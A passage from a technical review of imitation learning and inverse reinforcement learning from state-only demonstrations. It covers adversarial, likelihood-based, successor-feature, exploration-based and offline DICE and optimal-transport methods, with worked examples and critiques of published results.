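The claim of robustness does not carry over to the difference between two actions' transition matrices. The singular values of P − I are close to 1 because of the identity matrix, which does not appear in this difference. By standard random-matrix estimates, the largest singular value of the difference is about 2√2/√|S|, or 0.09 for 900 states and 0.06 for 2,500. In a large environment of this kind, every action scatters the agent almost evenly over all the states, so an expert's choices reveal little about its reward, even though the rank is as high as possible.

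Mazes are very different from these random environments because each cell leads to only a few neighbours. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to environments with obstacles, but in their model a state beside an obstacle can still lead to a fixed fraction of all states. For a deterministic maze, the corrected condition is easier to apply. If the agent can stay put as well as move, each cell is linked to its neighbours, so all cells in a connected maze are linked and a state-only reward is recoverable up to a constant.

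## Fitting a reward or policy with access to the environment

In the calculations so far, the observer knew the dynamics. In practice, a learner often has to discover them by running a policy in the environment or a simulator. It can compare the states it reaches with the recorded ones, adjust its policy and repeat. Methods that work this way differ in whether they match states or transitions, and in whether they produce a reusable reward or only a policy.

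### Matching states or transitions

The agent that tries to stay put and the agent that tries to switch both spend half their time in state 1, so a learner that matches only the state occupancy d could copy either one. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) concludes from cases like this that matching state occupancies is not really imitation learning. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, also say that matching state occupancies may fail on cyclic tasks. For example, walking forwards and walking backwards might pass through much the same poses in a different order.

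If the expert's reward depends only on the state, though, matching d is enough. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) uses this to justify matching states, and it matches pairs of states when the reward depends on both states in the pair.

State occupancies have the practical advantage that someone can write one down without a demonstration. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) suggests a bell curve centred on a goal, or a distribution that gives no weight to unsafe states. A plausible ρ is harder to specify by hand because it has to respect the dynamics of every step.

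### Adversarial matching of transitions

GAIfO, the method that Torabi and colleagues introduced, matches transitions. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator D(s,s′), which estimates the probability that a transition came from the learner and not the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner runs its policy and stores the pairs of successive states.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and the expert's, with a target of 1 for the learner's and 0 for the expert's.
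3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using −log D(s,s′) as the reward.

The learner therefore gets more reward for transitions that look like the expert's. With unlimited data, the best discriminator is

D(s,s′) = ρ(s,s′) / [ρ(s,s′) + ρE(s,s′)].

Suppose the expert in the two-state example always presses "go 1" and the learner starts by pressing both buttons equally often. Then each of the four transitions makes up 25% of the learner's steps.

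| Transition | Expert's share | D at the start | Reward at the start | Reward after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.69 |

At the start, moving to state 1 earns more from either state, so the policy shifts towards "go 1". Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ and the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, for every transition. A new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer either button. Ni and colleagues make the same point about GAIL and related methods, whose optimal discriminators also predict ½ everywhere. Stopping training earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the discriminator then reflects the difference between the expert and one particular unfinished policy.

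This also reveals a gap in the theory behind GAIfO. Torabi and colleagues start from a two-stage procedure, which first finds a cost c(s,s′) that favours the expert over other policies, with a penalty on the cost function, and then finds a policy that minimises this cost. Their Proposition 5.1 states that the procedure produces the same transitions as matching the expert directly. With the penalty they use for GAIfO, the first stage maximises

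Σ ρE(s,s′) log(1 − exp c(s,s′)) + min_π Σ ρ(s,s′) c(s,s′).

The second term can't exceed the expert's cost, so the whole expression is at most Σ ρE [log(1 − exp c) + c]. This bound is largest when exp c = ½ for every transition the expert makes, and a constant cost of −log 2 attains that maximum. If the expert makes every possible transition, this constant cost is the only solution. The second stage then minimises a constant, so it can return any policy. This doesn't affect the direct matching that GAIfO performs in practice.

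The gap arises because Torabi and colleagues dropped the entropy bonus to simplify their analysis. With a bonus of weight λ, the final policy is soft-optimal for the remaining reward, −c, so the discriminator retains some information. But the differences in −c needed to sustain a given policy shrink in proportion to λ. Torabi and colleagues note that GAIL's inventors set this weight to zero in more than 80% of their successful experiments.

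GAIfO imitated experts well in its original tests. Torabi and colleagues ran ten trials per task in a physics simulator and compared it with GAIL, which uses the expert's actions, and with BCO and TCN, which don't have access to them. BCO infers the missing actions, while TCN rewards the learner for being in the same state as the expert at the same time. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, and clearly better than BCO and TCN on most tasks, including those with a hopping and a walking robot. BCO did very well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly at swinging up a single one, perhaps because one wrong action in the sequence ruins the swing.

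With images instead of joint positions, GAIfO fell short of the expert. It still matched an agent that used images and received the true reward, which suggests that the images were the limiting factor. GAIfO did less well in Yang and colleagues' later experiments, described above, where it fell far behind GAIL on Hopper. The two studies used different simulators and implementations, and adversarial methods can be very sensitive to such differences.

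### Planning with fewer samples

GAIfO updates its policy using new transitions collected with the current policy. Burnwal and colleagues name this need for on-policy samples as one of the main limitations of this style of training. Collecting more samples takes computing time in a simulator, but on a robot it takes hours of operation and wears down the hardware.

A method can get more from each sample by learning a model of the dynamics and planning with it. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, or MPAIL, replaces the policy in adversarial imitation with a planner, which compares possible courses of action using a learned reward.

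A high success rate on the demonstrated task is weak evidence about the recovered reward, because it measures the reward, the planner and the dynamics model together. A reward that merely identified familiar states could produce the same rate. Testing the reward separately would require freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch, preferably with different dynamics.

### The gradient used by f-IRL

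Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward that passes the first part of that test. It learns a state-only reward r(s) such that an agent trained on it from scratch will match the expert's state occupancy. An outer loop updates the reward, and the policy is the soft-optimal one for the current reward. When the occupancies match, the reward stops changing but still varies across states.

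The method measures the mismatch with an f-divergence, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

L = Σ d(s) f(dE(s)/d(s)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Here d is the learner's state occupancy and dE is the expert's, both averaged over a task of T steps without discounting.

To reduce L, the method needs to know how a change in the reward changes d. Ni and colleagues assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(total reward/λ). Raising the reward in state s* then makes every trajectory that visits s* more likely. Writing n(s) for the number of visits to s in a trajectory, the effect on any state s is

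∂d(s)/∂r(s*) = cov(n(s), n(s*)) / (λT).

States that tend to occur in the same trajectories as s* become more common, and states that tend to occur in other trajectories become rarer. Applying the chain rule to L gives their main theorem. For a reward with parameters θ,

∇L = (1/λT) cov(Σₜ h(dE(sₜ)/d(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ)), with h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

For the divergence D(dE‖d), h(u) is −u. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner does. If dE = d, h has the same value everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the reward does not change.

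The assumption about trajectories is correct for deterministic dynamics but not for random ones, because a soft-optimal agent can change how often it presses a button but not how reliably the button works. In the two-state example with a single step from state 0 and λ = 1, let x be the reward for ending in state 1. At x = 0, the agent presses both buttons equally often and reaches state 1 half the time. The theorem gives 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip, as the derivative of this probability with respect to x. The actual probability is 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + e^(−0.6x)), which has a derivative of 0.09 at x = 0.

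The correct formula counts only the variation that comes from the agent's choices. The two buttons give a 20% or 80% chance of reaching state 1, and the variance of that chance is 0.09. Under either formula, the gradient is zero when the learner matches the expert exactly, so the error matters mostly for the path to the solution, or when an exact match isn't possible. The simulators in the experiments are deterministic, so the error shouldn't affect those results.

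In practice, f-IRL estimates dE/d with a discriminator on single states, D(s), which is retrained as the policy changes. It uses the discriminator only for this estimate and represents the reward with a separate network. For high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues also mix the expert's trajectories into the covariance. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert, but it provides more guidance when the two are far apart.

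### The f-IRL experiments

In the first experiment, Ni and colleagues used a simulated two-joint arm. They specified a target distribution of fingertip positions, concentrated around either one point or two, rather than providing demonstrations. Versions of f-IRL came closest to the target in both forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the baselines converged unstably.

They then trained on four locomotion tasks with one, four or sixteen expert trajectories. The table gives the return with one trajectory as a fraction of the expert's return, averaged over three seeds. The f-IRL row uses the divergence D(dE‖d). Behavioural cloning copies recorded actions, f-MAX-RKL is an adversarial method that returns only a policy, and MaxEnt IRL fits the reward by maximum likelihood. All the discriminators and rewards used only states.

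| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-MAX-RKL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| New agent, MaxEnt IRL reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| New agent, f-IRL reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

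The last two rows matter most for inverse reinforcement learning. (The final row averages three versions of f-IRL.) For these rows, Ni and colleagues discarded the learned policies, trained new agents on the learned rewards and scored those agents with the true reward. The new agents did about as well as the original learners, so the learned rewards encode the behaviour.

f-IRL's advantage over MaxEnt IRL is less convincing. It appears mainly on Ant, where MaxEnt IRL's return over three seeds had a mean of 3,179 and a standard deviation of 2,721. One or more failed runs could explain that mean, and a new agent trained on the MaxEnt IRL reward scored 0.79. AIRL's scores are so low that they probably reflect the implementation. Ni and colleagues report that AIRL performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

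Another experiment used the learned reward to help with exploration. An agent starts in one corner of a square room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a tiny region in the opposite corner. The other two corners give a reward of 0.1, and standard reinforcement learning always ended up at one of them. Ni and colleagues first ran f-IRL with a uniform target occupancy, which produced a reward that increases with distance from the start. They then added γr(s′) − r(s) to the task's own reward, and the agent reached the goal under a wider range of settings. This is potential shaping, which can't change the optimal policy, so the experiment shows that the learned function helps guide exploration but doesn't test whether it is the right reward.

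The transfer test comes closest to that. A simulated four-legged robot demonstrated running forwards. A new agent then trained on the learned reward in a body with two of its four legs shrunk and disabled. The original gait did not work in this body, so the agent had to find another way to move.

| What was transferred | Return on the disabled robot |
|---|---|
| GAIL policy | −29.9 |
| AIRL reward | 130.3 |
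| f-IRL reward | 141.1 |
| MaxEnt IRL reward | 145.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The learned rewards clearly transferred better than the policy. But the f-IRL reward produced only 45% of the true reward's return, slightly less than the MaxEnt IRL reward did. Ni and colleagues took the GAIL and AIRL figures from the original AIRL paper because they could not reproduce AIRL's performance, and they don't know how many demonstrations that paper used. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL's best seed reached 232.5, or 74% of the true reward's return. They compare this with the same figures for the other methods, which is unfair because those methods didn't get the extra demonstrations or the choice of the best seed.

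Ni and colleagues also claim that f-IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant. They rely on Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper, which fails for some random dynamics, as the previous section showed. Even where such a theorem holds, it assumes an exact fit everywhere, and a few trajectories of a healthy robot provide little information about the reward for crawling on two legs.

### Maximum likelihood without actions

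MaxEnt IRL did nearly as well as f-IRL with a simpler update. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) formulates the problem as choosing the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest likelihood. If the reward depends only on the state, it can be fitted without recorded actions because they drop out of the calculation.

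For a soft-optimal policy, λ log π(a|s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s). Averaging this over the expert's state-action occupancy and applying the linear-program identity gives

λ Σ μE(s,a) log π(a|s) = Σ dE(s) r(s) − (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s) V(s).

The left-hand side is λ times the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and the right-hand side depends only on the expert's states. The right-hand side is also the negative of the function F from the previous section, so minimising F maximises the likelihood. It equals the expert's total reward minus the best value available under r, which includes an entropy bonus. If we add the expert's own entropy bonus, which doesn't depend on r, the difference measures how far the expert falls short of that best value. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the reward under which the expert comes closest to being soft-optimal.

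Zeng and colleagues derive the gradient of the log-likelihood. For a table of state rewards, and apart from a constant factor, it is

dE(s) − d(s).

So the algorithm raises the reward of states that the expert visits more than the learner, and lowers the reward of the others. It needs no discriminator or density ratio. In the two-state example with λ = 1 and dE(1) = 0.56, equal initial rewards give d(1) = 0.5. If each update adds 40 times dE(1) − d(1) to the reward difference r(1) − r(0), the reward difference goes from 0 to 2.40, then 2.73, then 2.80, approaching the solution of 2.82 from the previous section.

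Each of those updates requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Finding it every time takes a lot of computation in a large task, so Zeng and colleagues alternate a single policy improvement with a single reward update. The policy has to adapt faster than the reward, or the gradient will be based on an outdated policy. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² updates of each kind are enough to reach an approximately stationary point, where ε measures the remaining error. Every stationary point is a global maximum if the reward is linear in known features, which includes a table with one entry per state, but this is not guaranteed if the reward is a neural network.

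This method uses the likelihood of the unseen actions, so it ignores the order of the states. One could instead maximise the likelihood of the recorded transitions, Σ ρE(s,s′) log Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s,a). This uses the order but requires a model of the dynamics. The objective is also not always concave in the reward, so the search can stop at a local maximum.

### IQ-Learn with the learner's own actions

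IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, avoids alternating between a reward and a policy. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, IQ-Learn searches over a single function Q(s,a), which implicitly represents both. The policy is proportional to exp(Q/λ), and the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)|s,a], with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Without its regulariser, the objective is the expert's total reward minus the starting value, as in maximum likelihood. The reward now depends on the action, so evaluating it at the expert's states requires the expert's actions. The state-only variant instead draws an action from the learner's current policy at each recorded state and evaluates the reward for that action.

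The gradient shows what this substitution achieves. Hold the drawn actions fixed and change Q slightly, so that V(s) changes by δ(s). The objective then changes by

Σ δ(s) [dE(s) − (1−γ)ν₀(s) − γ Σ dE(s′)π(a|s′)P(s|s′,a)],

where the second sum runs over s′ and a. The bracket is the Bellman flow constraint, with the expert's states and the learner's actions. It is zero in every state exactly when the learner's policy would produce dE. The substitution is therefore a sound way to find a compatible policy, even though the actions it draws may be nothing like the expert's.

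The condition doesn't determine which compatible policy the method finds. If dE(1) = 0.5, an agent that usually tries to stay and one that usually tries to switch both satisfy it. Their Q functions imply different rewards, and which one the method returns depends on the regulariser and the starting point. To get the unique answer from the previous section, the method would have to force r(s,a) to be the same for every action, which an unconstrained Q function does not do.

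Zeng and colleagues object more generally that IQ-Learn's approximate Q function depends heavily on the environment's dynamics and doesn't strictly satisfy the equation that links it to a reward. They conclude that the method's rewards are poorly suited to new environments, even though its policies work well in the original one.

### Matching successor features

Successor-feature matching, from Jain and colleagues, needs no reward model at all. The designer or a learning algorithm first provides some features φ(s), such as speed and height. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect to collect. If the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s), the expert's total exceeds the learner's by

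w·(ψE − ψ),

where ψE and ψ are the successor features of the expert and the learner from the starting distribution. Among weights of a given size, this gap is largest when w points in the direction of ψE − ψ. The learner can therefore estimate ψ, subtract it from the recorded average and improve its policy in that direction, without training a discriminator.

The learner is matched to the expert only in what the features measure. With a single feature that is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, a learner that presses buttons at random matches the expert that tries to stay put. A feature that counts changes of state would reveal the difference, since the expert changes state on 20% of its steps and the learner on 50%. Once the match is exact, w becomes zero and the signal disappears, as in GAIfO, so the method returns only a policy.

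### The cost of finding the right actions

All these methods have to find which actions produce the recorded states. If the dynamics are known, the learner can calculate them. Otherwise it has to try the actions, and the number of trials it needs grows with the number of actions.

Suppose there are 100 buttons, and each leads randomly to a good state or a bad one. The record shows that the expert reached the good state 60% of the time, but not which button it pressed. Every other button leads to the good state 50% of the time. Telling 60% from 50% takes on the order of 100 presses per button, and the learner may have to test most of the buttons. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 60%. If the record included actions, the learner could press the same button as the expert without testing the others.

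Kidambi and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound by relating the problem to a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of choosing between options with unknown payoffs. They show that in some environments with A actions, any algorithm given state-only demonstrations, even infinitely many, has expected cumulative regret of at least order √(AT) over T episodes. Cumulative regret is the total amount by which the learner does worse than the best policy. The average regret per episode is therefore at least of order √(A/T), so reducing it to ε takes at least on the order of A/ε² episodes.

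Behavioural cloning, which uses recorded actions, has an error of order H²√(S ln A/N) in a task with S states, A actions, H steps and N expert samples. This error depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, so Kidambi and colleagues call the gap exponential. The comparison is between different resources, since N is the number of demonstrations and T is the number of attempts the learner makes. The result doesn't mean that learning from states takes exponentially long in the length of the task.

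Recorded states are still far more useful than no demonstration. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) describes deterministic tasks with two actions and 2^H − 1 states, where ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H. Given one recorded sequence of states, an algorithm can find the expert's policy in a number of attempts proportional to H by trying both actions at each step and keeping the one that leads to the next recorded state.

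Sun and colleagues' own algorithm, FAIL, extends this step-by-step approach to random dynamics and very large state spaces. It learns a separate policy for each time step. At step h, it keeps the earlier policies fixed, samples actions uniformly at random, and searches for a policy that makes the distribution of states at step h + 1 match the expert's. A discriminator from a limited class 𝓕 measures the mismatch.

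They prove that the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε + H²ε′, using on the order of

(HA/ε²) log(|Π||𝓕|/δ)

trajectories. Here |Π| and |𝓕| are the numbers of candidate policies and discriminators, and δ is the probability of failure. The number of states doesn't appear, so the bound can apply to images. Because the error is multiplied by H², getting a total error of η from the first term requires ε = η/H², and the number of trajectories grows as H⁵.

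The other term, ε′, comes from the discriminators and doesn't shrink with more data. Sun and colleagues assume that the discriminator class contains the expert's value function, but that alone doesn't make ε′ zero. It is zero if, for every discriminator at step h + 1, the class for step h also contains that discriminator's expected value after one step of the expert's policy. An unrestricted class meets this condition, but Sun and colleagues show that in a huge state space, two samples from the same policy may have no states in common. Unrestricted discriminators can then separate two samples from the expert as easily as they separate the expert from another policy.

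In simulations with discretised actions, FAIL did much better than a state-only version of GAIL on two reaching tasks that gave a reward only for success. GAIL compares states averaged over the whole episode, while FAIL checks whether the learner ends in the right place. On a longer swimming task, GAIL sometimes did better, probably because FAIL has to learn 100 separate policies from the same amount of data.

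MobILE, from Kidambi and colleagues, learns one policy for all time steps and explores more deliberately. It fits a model of the dynamics to all its past experience, and then trains a policy inside the model to match the expert's states. The policy's objective includes a bonus b(s,a) for actions whose effects the model is unsure about. For a discriminator f, the cost of a step is

f(s) − b(s,a).

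Where the model is uncertain, the bonus cancels the penalty for being in states the expert didn't visit, so the learner can explore. As the model improves, the bonus shrinks and the learner has to imitate the expert.

For a finite task, the best policy MobILE finds in T episodes has an expected cost above the expert's of at most order

H³S√A/√T + H√(ln|𝓕|/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors in the first term. The first term is the price of exploration and the second comes from having limited demonstrations. The dependence on A and T matches the lower bound. The dependence on H is discouraging, since doubling the length of the task multiplies the required number of episodes by up to 64, but this is an upper bound and may be pessimistic. It holds for random dynamics and random experts, and does not require each transition to have a unique action. Like the bound for FAIL, it assumes that the true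 cost depends only on the states.

Kidambi and colleagues tested MobILE on five simulated control tasks with five seeds each. With 10 expert trajectories, its return was 1.14 times the expert's at balancing a pole, 1.01 at reaching, 1.11 at hopping and 0.98 at walking. At swimming, the ratio was 1.25 with 40 trajectories, and the results with 10 were very erratic. A learner that reproduced the expert's states exactly would score about 1 under a state-based reward, so the higher scores reflect departures from the expert that happened to increase the return.

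Removing the bonus slowed or prevented learning, even though random actions still provided some exploration. Behavioural cloning from recorded actions was competitive with MobILE on these deterministic tasks, but it failed on a version of pole balancing with random dynamics, which MobILE solved. These experiments test only the policy. MobILE's discriminators, like GAIfO's, distinguish the learner from the expert, so they measure nothing once the two match.

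## Fitting from a fixed dataset

Sometimes a learner can't interact with its environment, because mistakes would be dangerous or the robot is no longer available. In this offline setting, it learns from two datasets. The first shows which states the learner should reach, and contains a few expert trajectories, often just one, recorded without actions. The second is larger and includes actions, but comes from behaviour of unknown quality, such as a robot's old logs. The learner uses it to work out what the actions do.

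Many methods for this setting belong to a family called DICE (distribution correction estimation). Burnwal and colleagues describe these methods as first estimating a good occupancy and then training a policy from it. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMODICE, which applies this approach to expert demonstrations that lack recorded actions.

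### A bound that uses only recorded data

Write μO and dO for the state-action and state occupancies of the larger dataset, and πO for the policy that they imply. SMODICE aims to minimise D(d‖dE), the divergence between the learner's states and the expert's. Estimating this directly would require running the learner's policy. Multiplying and dividing by dO(s) inside the logarithm brings in the dataset:

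D(d‖dE) = Σ d(s) log[dO(s)/dE(s)] + D(d‖dO).

Adding actions to a comparison can only increase the divergence, so D(d‖dO) is at most D(μ‖μO), and

D(d‖dE) ≤ Σ d(s) log[dO(s)/dE(s)] + D(μ‖μO).

Minimising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

Σ d(s)R(s) − D(μ‖μO), with R(s) = log[dE(s)/dO(s)].

The learner therefore gets more for states that are commoner in the expert's record than in the dataset, and pays a penalty for behaving differently from the dataset. In a small task, R comes from counting states. In a large one, a discriminator c(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the expert, and R(s) = log c(s) − log[1 − c(s)]. (The formula for R printed in the paper has the wrong sign.)

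The bound can be very loose. The gap between its two sides is

Σ d(s) D(π(·|s)‖πO(·|s)),

so SMODICE also penalises every departure from the dataset's choice of actions. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always presses "go 1" and the dataset comes from an agent that presses buttons at random. Imitating the expert perfectly makes D(d‖dE) zero, but the right-hand side of the bound is log 2, or 0.69. Continuing to press buttons at random gives only 0.05. The best compromise presses "go 1" 54% of the time, which is barely an imitation at all.

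### The dual and the weighted regression

To maximise the objective without running a policy, attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow constraint for each state, as in the occupancy linear program. With R as the reward, the loss is again L(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] − R(s). Let α be the weight on the penalty, which SMODICE sets to 1, and write the penalty as Σ μO(s,a) f(x(s,a)), where x = μ/μO and f is the convex function that defines the divergence. The terms involving μ then separate, and each state and action contributes

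μO(s,a) [−L(s,a)x − αf(x)].

Maximising over x ≥ 0 one pair at a time leaves a problem in V alone:

minimise (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)V(s) + α Σ μO(s,a) f*(−L(s,a)/α),

where f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) for x ≥ 0. The starting states and the dataset supply everything this needs.

The first term is the objective of the dual linear program. That program required L(s,a) ≥ 0 for every action, and the second term replaces this constraint. With f(x) = ½(x − 1)², for example, the penalty on negative losses becomes infinitely steep as α goes to zero, which restores the constraint for actions in the dataset. Actions missing from the dataset have μO(s,a) = 0 and drop out of the second term, so V is the value function of a task in which only the recorded actions exist.

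The maximising x also gives the new policy. It is the factor by which the best occupancy exceeds the dataset's, and for this f it equals

w(s,a) = max{0, 1 − L(s,a)/α}.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, w is proportional to exp(−L/α). SMODICE trains the policy by supervised learning on the dataset, weighting each recorded action by w(s,a). In the example, V(1) − V(0) is 0.57, and the weights in state 0 are 1.06 for "go 1" and 0.89 for "go 0", so the trained policy chooses "go 1" in that state 54% of the time.

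Splitting training into a discriminator, a value function and a regression is meant to make it more stable. Online methods alternate between updating the policy and the value function, and errors in one can cause errors in the other when no new experience corrects them.

Ma and colleagues allow any divergence that is at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the squared divergence above doesn't always qualify. Between "always go 1" and random buttons, the squared divergence is 0.59 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.74. Dropping the factor of ½ would fix this.

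### The log ratio is a pseudo-reward

R depends on the dataset as much as on the expert, although it looks like a learned reward and SMODICE optimises it like one. Take the soft-optimal expert from earlier, with d(1) = 0.56 and a true reward 2.82 higher in state 1 than in state 0. If the dataset comes from an agent that presses buttons at random, R is 0.24 higher in state 1. If it comes from an agent that presses "go 1" 90% of the time, dO(1) is 0.62 and R is 0.25 lower in state 1. The preferred state changes even though the expert is the same, because the second agent spends more time in state 1 than the expert does and R corrects for the excess.

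A new agent trained on R without the penalty would also spend more time in state 1 than the expert did. With the random dataset, it would always press "go 1" and spend 65% of its time there.

To recover an actual reward, one can estimate the dynamics from the dataset and then apply the earlier methods for state-only rewards. With enough data, both datasets lead to the same reward. This requires examples of every available action in the states the expert visited, because inferring the expert's reward depends on the actions it rejected as well as those it chose.

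### Matching transitions

The state version of SMODICE can't learn to stay put. That expert has d(1) = 0.5, the same as the random dataset, so R is zero everywhere and the learner keeps pressing buttons at random. Repeating the derivation with transitions replaces R(s) by

R(s,s′) = log[ρE(s,s′)/ρO(s,s′)].

This is 0.47 for staying and −0.92 for switching, and the learner now presses the button for its current state 70% of the time. LobsDICE, a DICE method from 2022, matches transitions this way.

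The transition version also has a tighter bound. D(ρ‖ρO) exceeds D(μ‖μO) only by the inverse dynamics disagreement between the learner and the dataset, so the bound is exact if each transition has a unique action. Even then, the state version would still penalise departures from the dataset's policy.

Avoiding the bound altogether is harder. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) explains that applying the usual DICE change of variables directly to transitions requires knowing where the learner's policy would lead from the expert's states. This requires a forward model of the dynamics, which is difficult to estimate.

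*A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a method called DILO. DILO treats the pair (s,s′) as one enlarged state and considers the occupancy of (s,s′,a′), where a′ is the action taken in s′. It mixes the same proportion of the dataset's occupancy into the learner's and the expert's occupancies, then compares the two mixtures. The mixtures are equal only if the original occupancies are, so DILO can use the dataset without changing the target.

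The multiplier is now a function of two states, V(s,s′), and the dual contains the quantity

γE[V(s′,s″)|s′,a′] − V(s,s′).

The expert's action a′ matters only through the expected value of the next step. DILO replaces that expectation with the value of the recorded transition from s′ to s″, so it can learn from triples of successive states without a discriminator or the missing action.

The replacement is exact for deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, it introduces a bias because f* is convex, so the average of f* over outcomes exceeds f* of the average. More demonstrations can't remove the bias, since the observer doesn't know which of the expert's steps used the same action.

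Randomness also affects DILO's last step, which trains the policy on the dataset with weights exp[τV(s,s′)], where τ sets how strongly to favour good transitions. Each action is weighted by the state it happened to lead to. In the random-button dataset, 20% of the moves from state 0 to state 1 came from "go 0" misfiring. So even with a large τ and a V that strongly favours moving to state 1, the learned policy presses "go 1" only 80% of the time in state 0.

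*IOSTOM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2025) removes actions from the training objective. Its method learns an implicit policy, which gives the probability of each next state instead of each action, and then infers actions from it without training an inverse dynamics model. The paper reports substantially better results than earlier methods and more efficient use of data. When the dynamics are random, an implicit policy must give next-state probabilities that some mix of actions can produce. In the two-button example, the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1 must be between 0.2 and 0.8.

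### When the dataset misses an expert state

Ma and colleagues assume that the dataset covers the expert's states:

dO(s) > 0 whenever dE(s) > 0.

They point out that this is a much weaker assumption than that of earlier offline methods, which required every action in every state. They also regard it as a technical condition that SMODICE doesn't need in practice. However, their finite-sample guarantee for small tasks does require every action in every state. Its error bound is proportional to 1/m², where m is the smallest entry of μO, so the bound becomes infinite if any action is missing.

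Suppose a start room has four buttons, A to D, and three other rooms, left, middle and right, stand in a row. Button A leads to the left room and B to the middle one. Nobody in the dataset has pressed C or D. In the recording, the expert goes to the right room and stays there.

R is infinite in the right room, but that room never appears in the dataset, so this value has no effect on training. In the left and middle rooms, dE is zero, so R is minus infinity. A practical discriminator would give large finite penalties there instead. If these penalties are equal, SMODICE favors neither room and reproduces the dataset's proportions of A and B.

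No offline method can solve this task reliably. One of the untried buttons may open the right room, but neither dataset shows which.

Covering the state isn't enough either. If someone in the dataset reached the right room through a side door from the middle one, the assumption would hold for that room. But the only route there in the dataset would still pass through the middle room, which the expert never entered, so D(d‖dE) would remain infinite.

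### Distances and trajectory embeddings

A learner that can't reach the right room might at least go next door. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives it no reason to do so, because it compares probabilities one state at a time. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, survey an alternative that asks how far one distribution would have to move to become another. Given a distance c(s,s̃) between states, the optimal-transport or Wasserstein distance is

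the minimum of Σ T(s,s̃)c(s,s̃),

where T(s,s̃) ≥ 0 is the share moved from s to s̃. The shares leaving each s must add up to d(s), and those arriving at each s̃ must add up to dE(s̃).

If neighbouring rooms are one unit apart and γ is 0.5, the learner and the expert both spend half their discounted time in the start room, so that half has no transport cost. Moving the other half to the right room has a transport cost of 0.5 from the middle room and 1 from the left, so the learner should press B. If the dynamics and distances are known, this is still a linear program, and its unknowns are the entries of μ and T.

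A poorly chosen distance can give the wrong answer. For example, pressing B is a mistake if the middle room is a dead end and the left room has a passage to the right one. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) presents PW-DICE, a method that learns the distance from data. PW-DICE uses the primal form above because the dual form used in earlier Wasserstein methods restricted the choice of distance. Yan and colleagues show that their framework includes SMODICE as a special case.

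*Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2025) applies occupancy matching to imitation from a single new demonstration. Methods that treat the demonstration as a list of goals can be short-sighted, since the quickest way to reach one goal may make later goals harder to reach.

Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, measure distances between stretches of trajectory. Their method, TGE, trains a diffusion model on the larger dataset by adding noise to segments of 32 steps and learning to remove it. Part of the network then turns each segment, with its actions blanked out, into a vector z. The pseudo-reward is the average of

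−log(1 + ‖z − zE‖/σ)

over the nearest expert vectors zE, where σ is a scale. It declines gradually with distance, so the learner can rank two bad trajectories even if neither resembles the expert's. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises it. Using single states instead of segments made the results much worse.

Qu and colleagues justify this pseudo-reward as minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ d(s) log dE(s). Matching the expert would mean minimising D(d‖dE), which is the cross-entropy minus the learner's own entropy. Without the entropy term, the best policy spends as much time as possible wherever the expert is most often. For the expert with d(1) = 0.56, this again means always pressing "go 1". In practice, the penalties that offline algorithms place on leaving the data may limit the problem.

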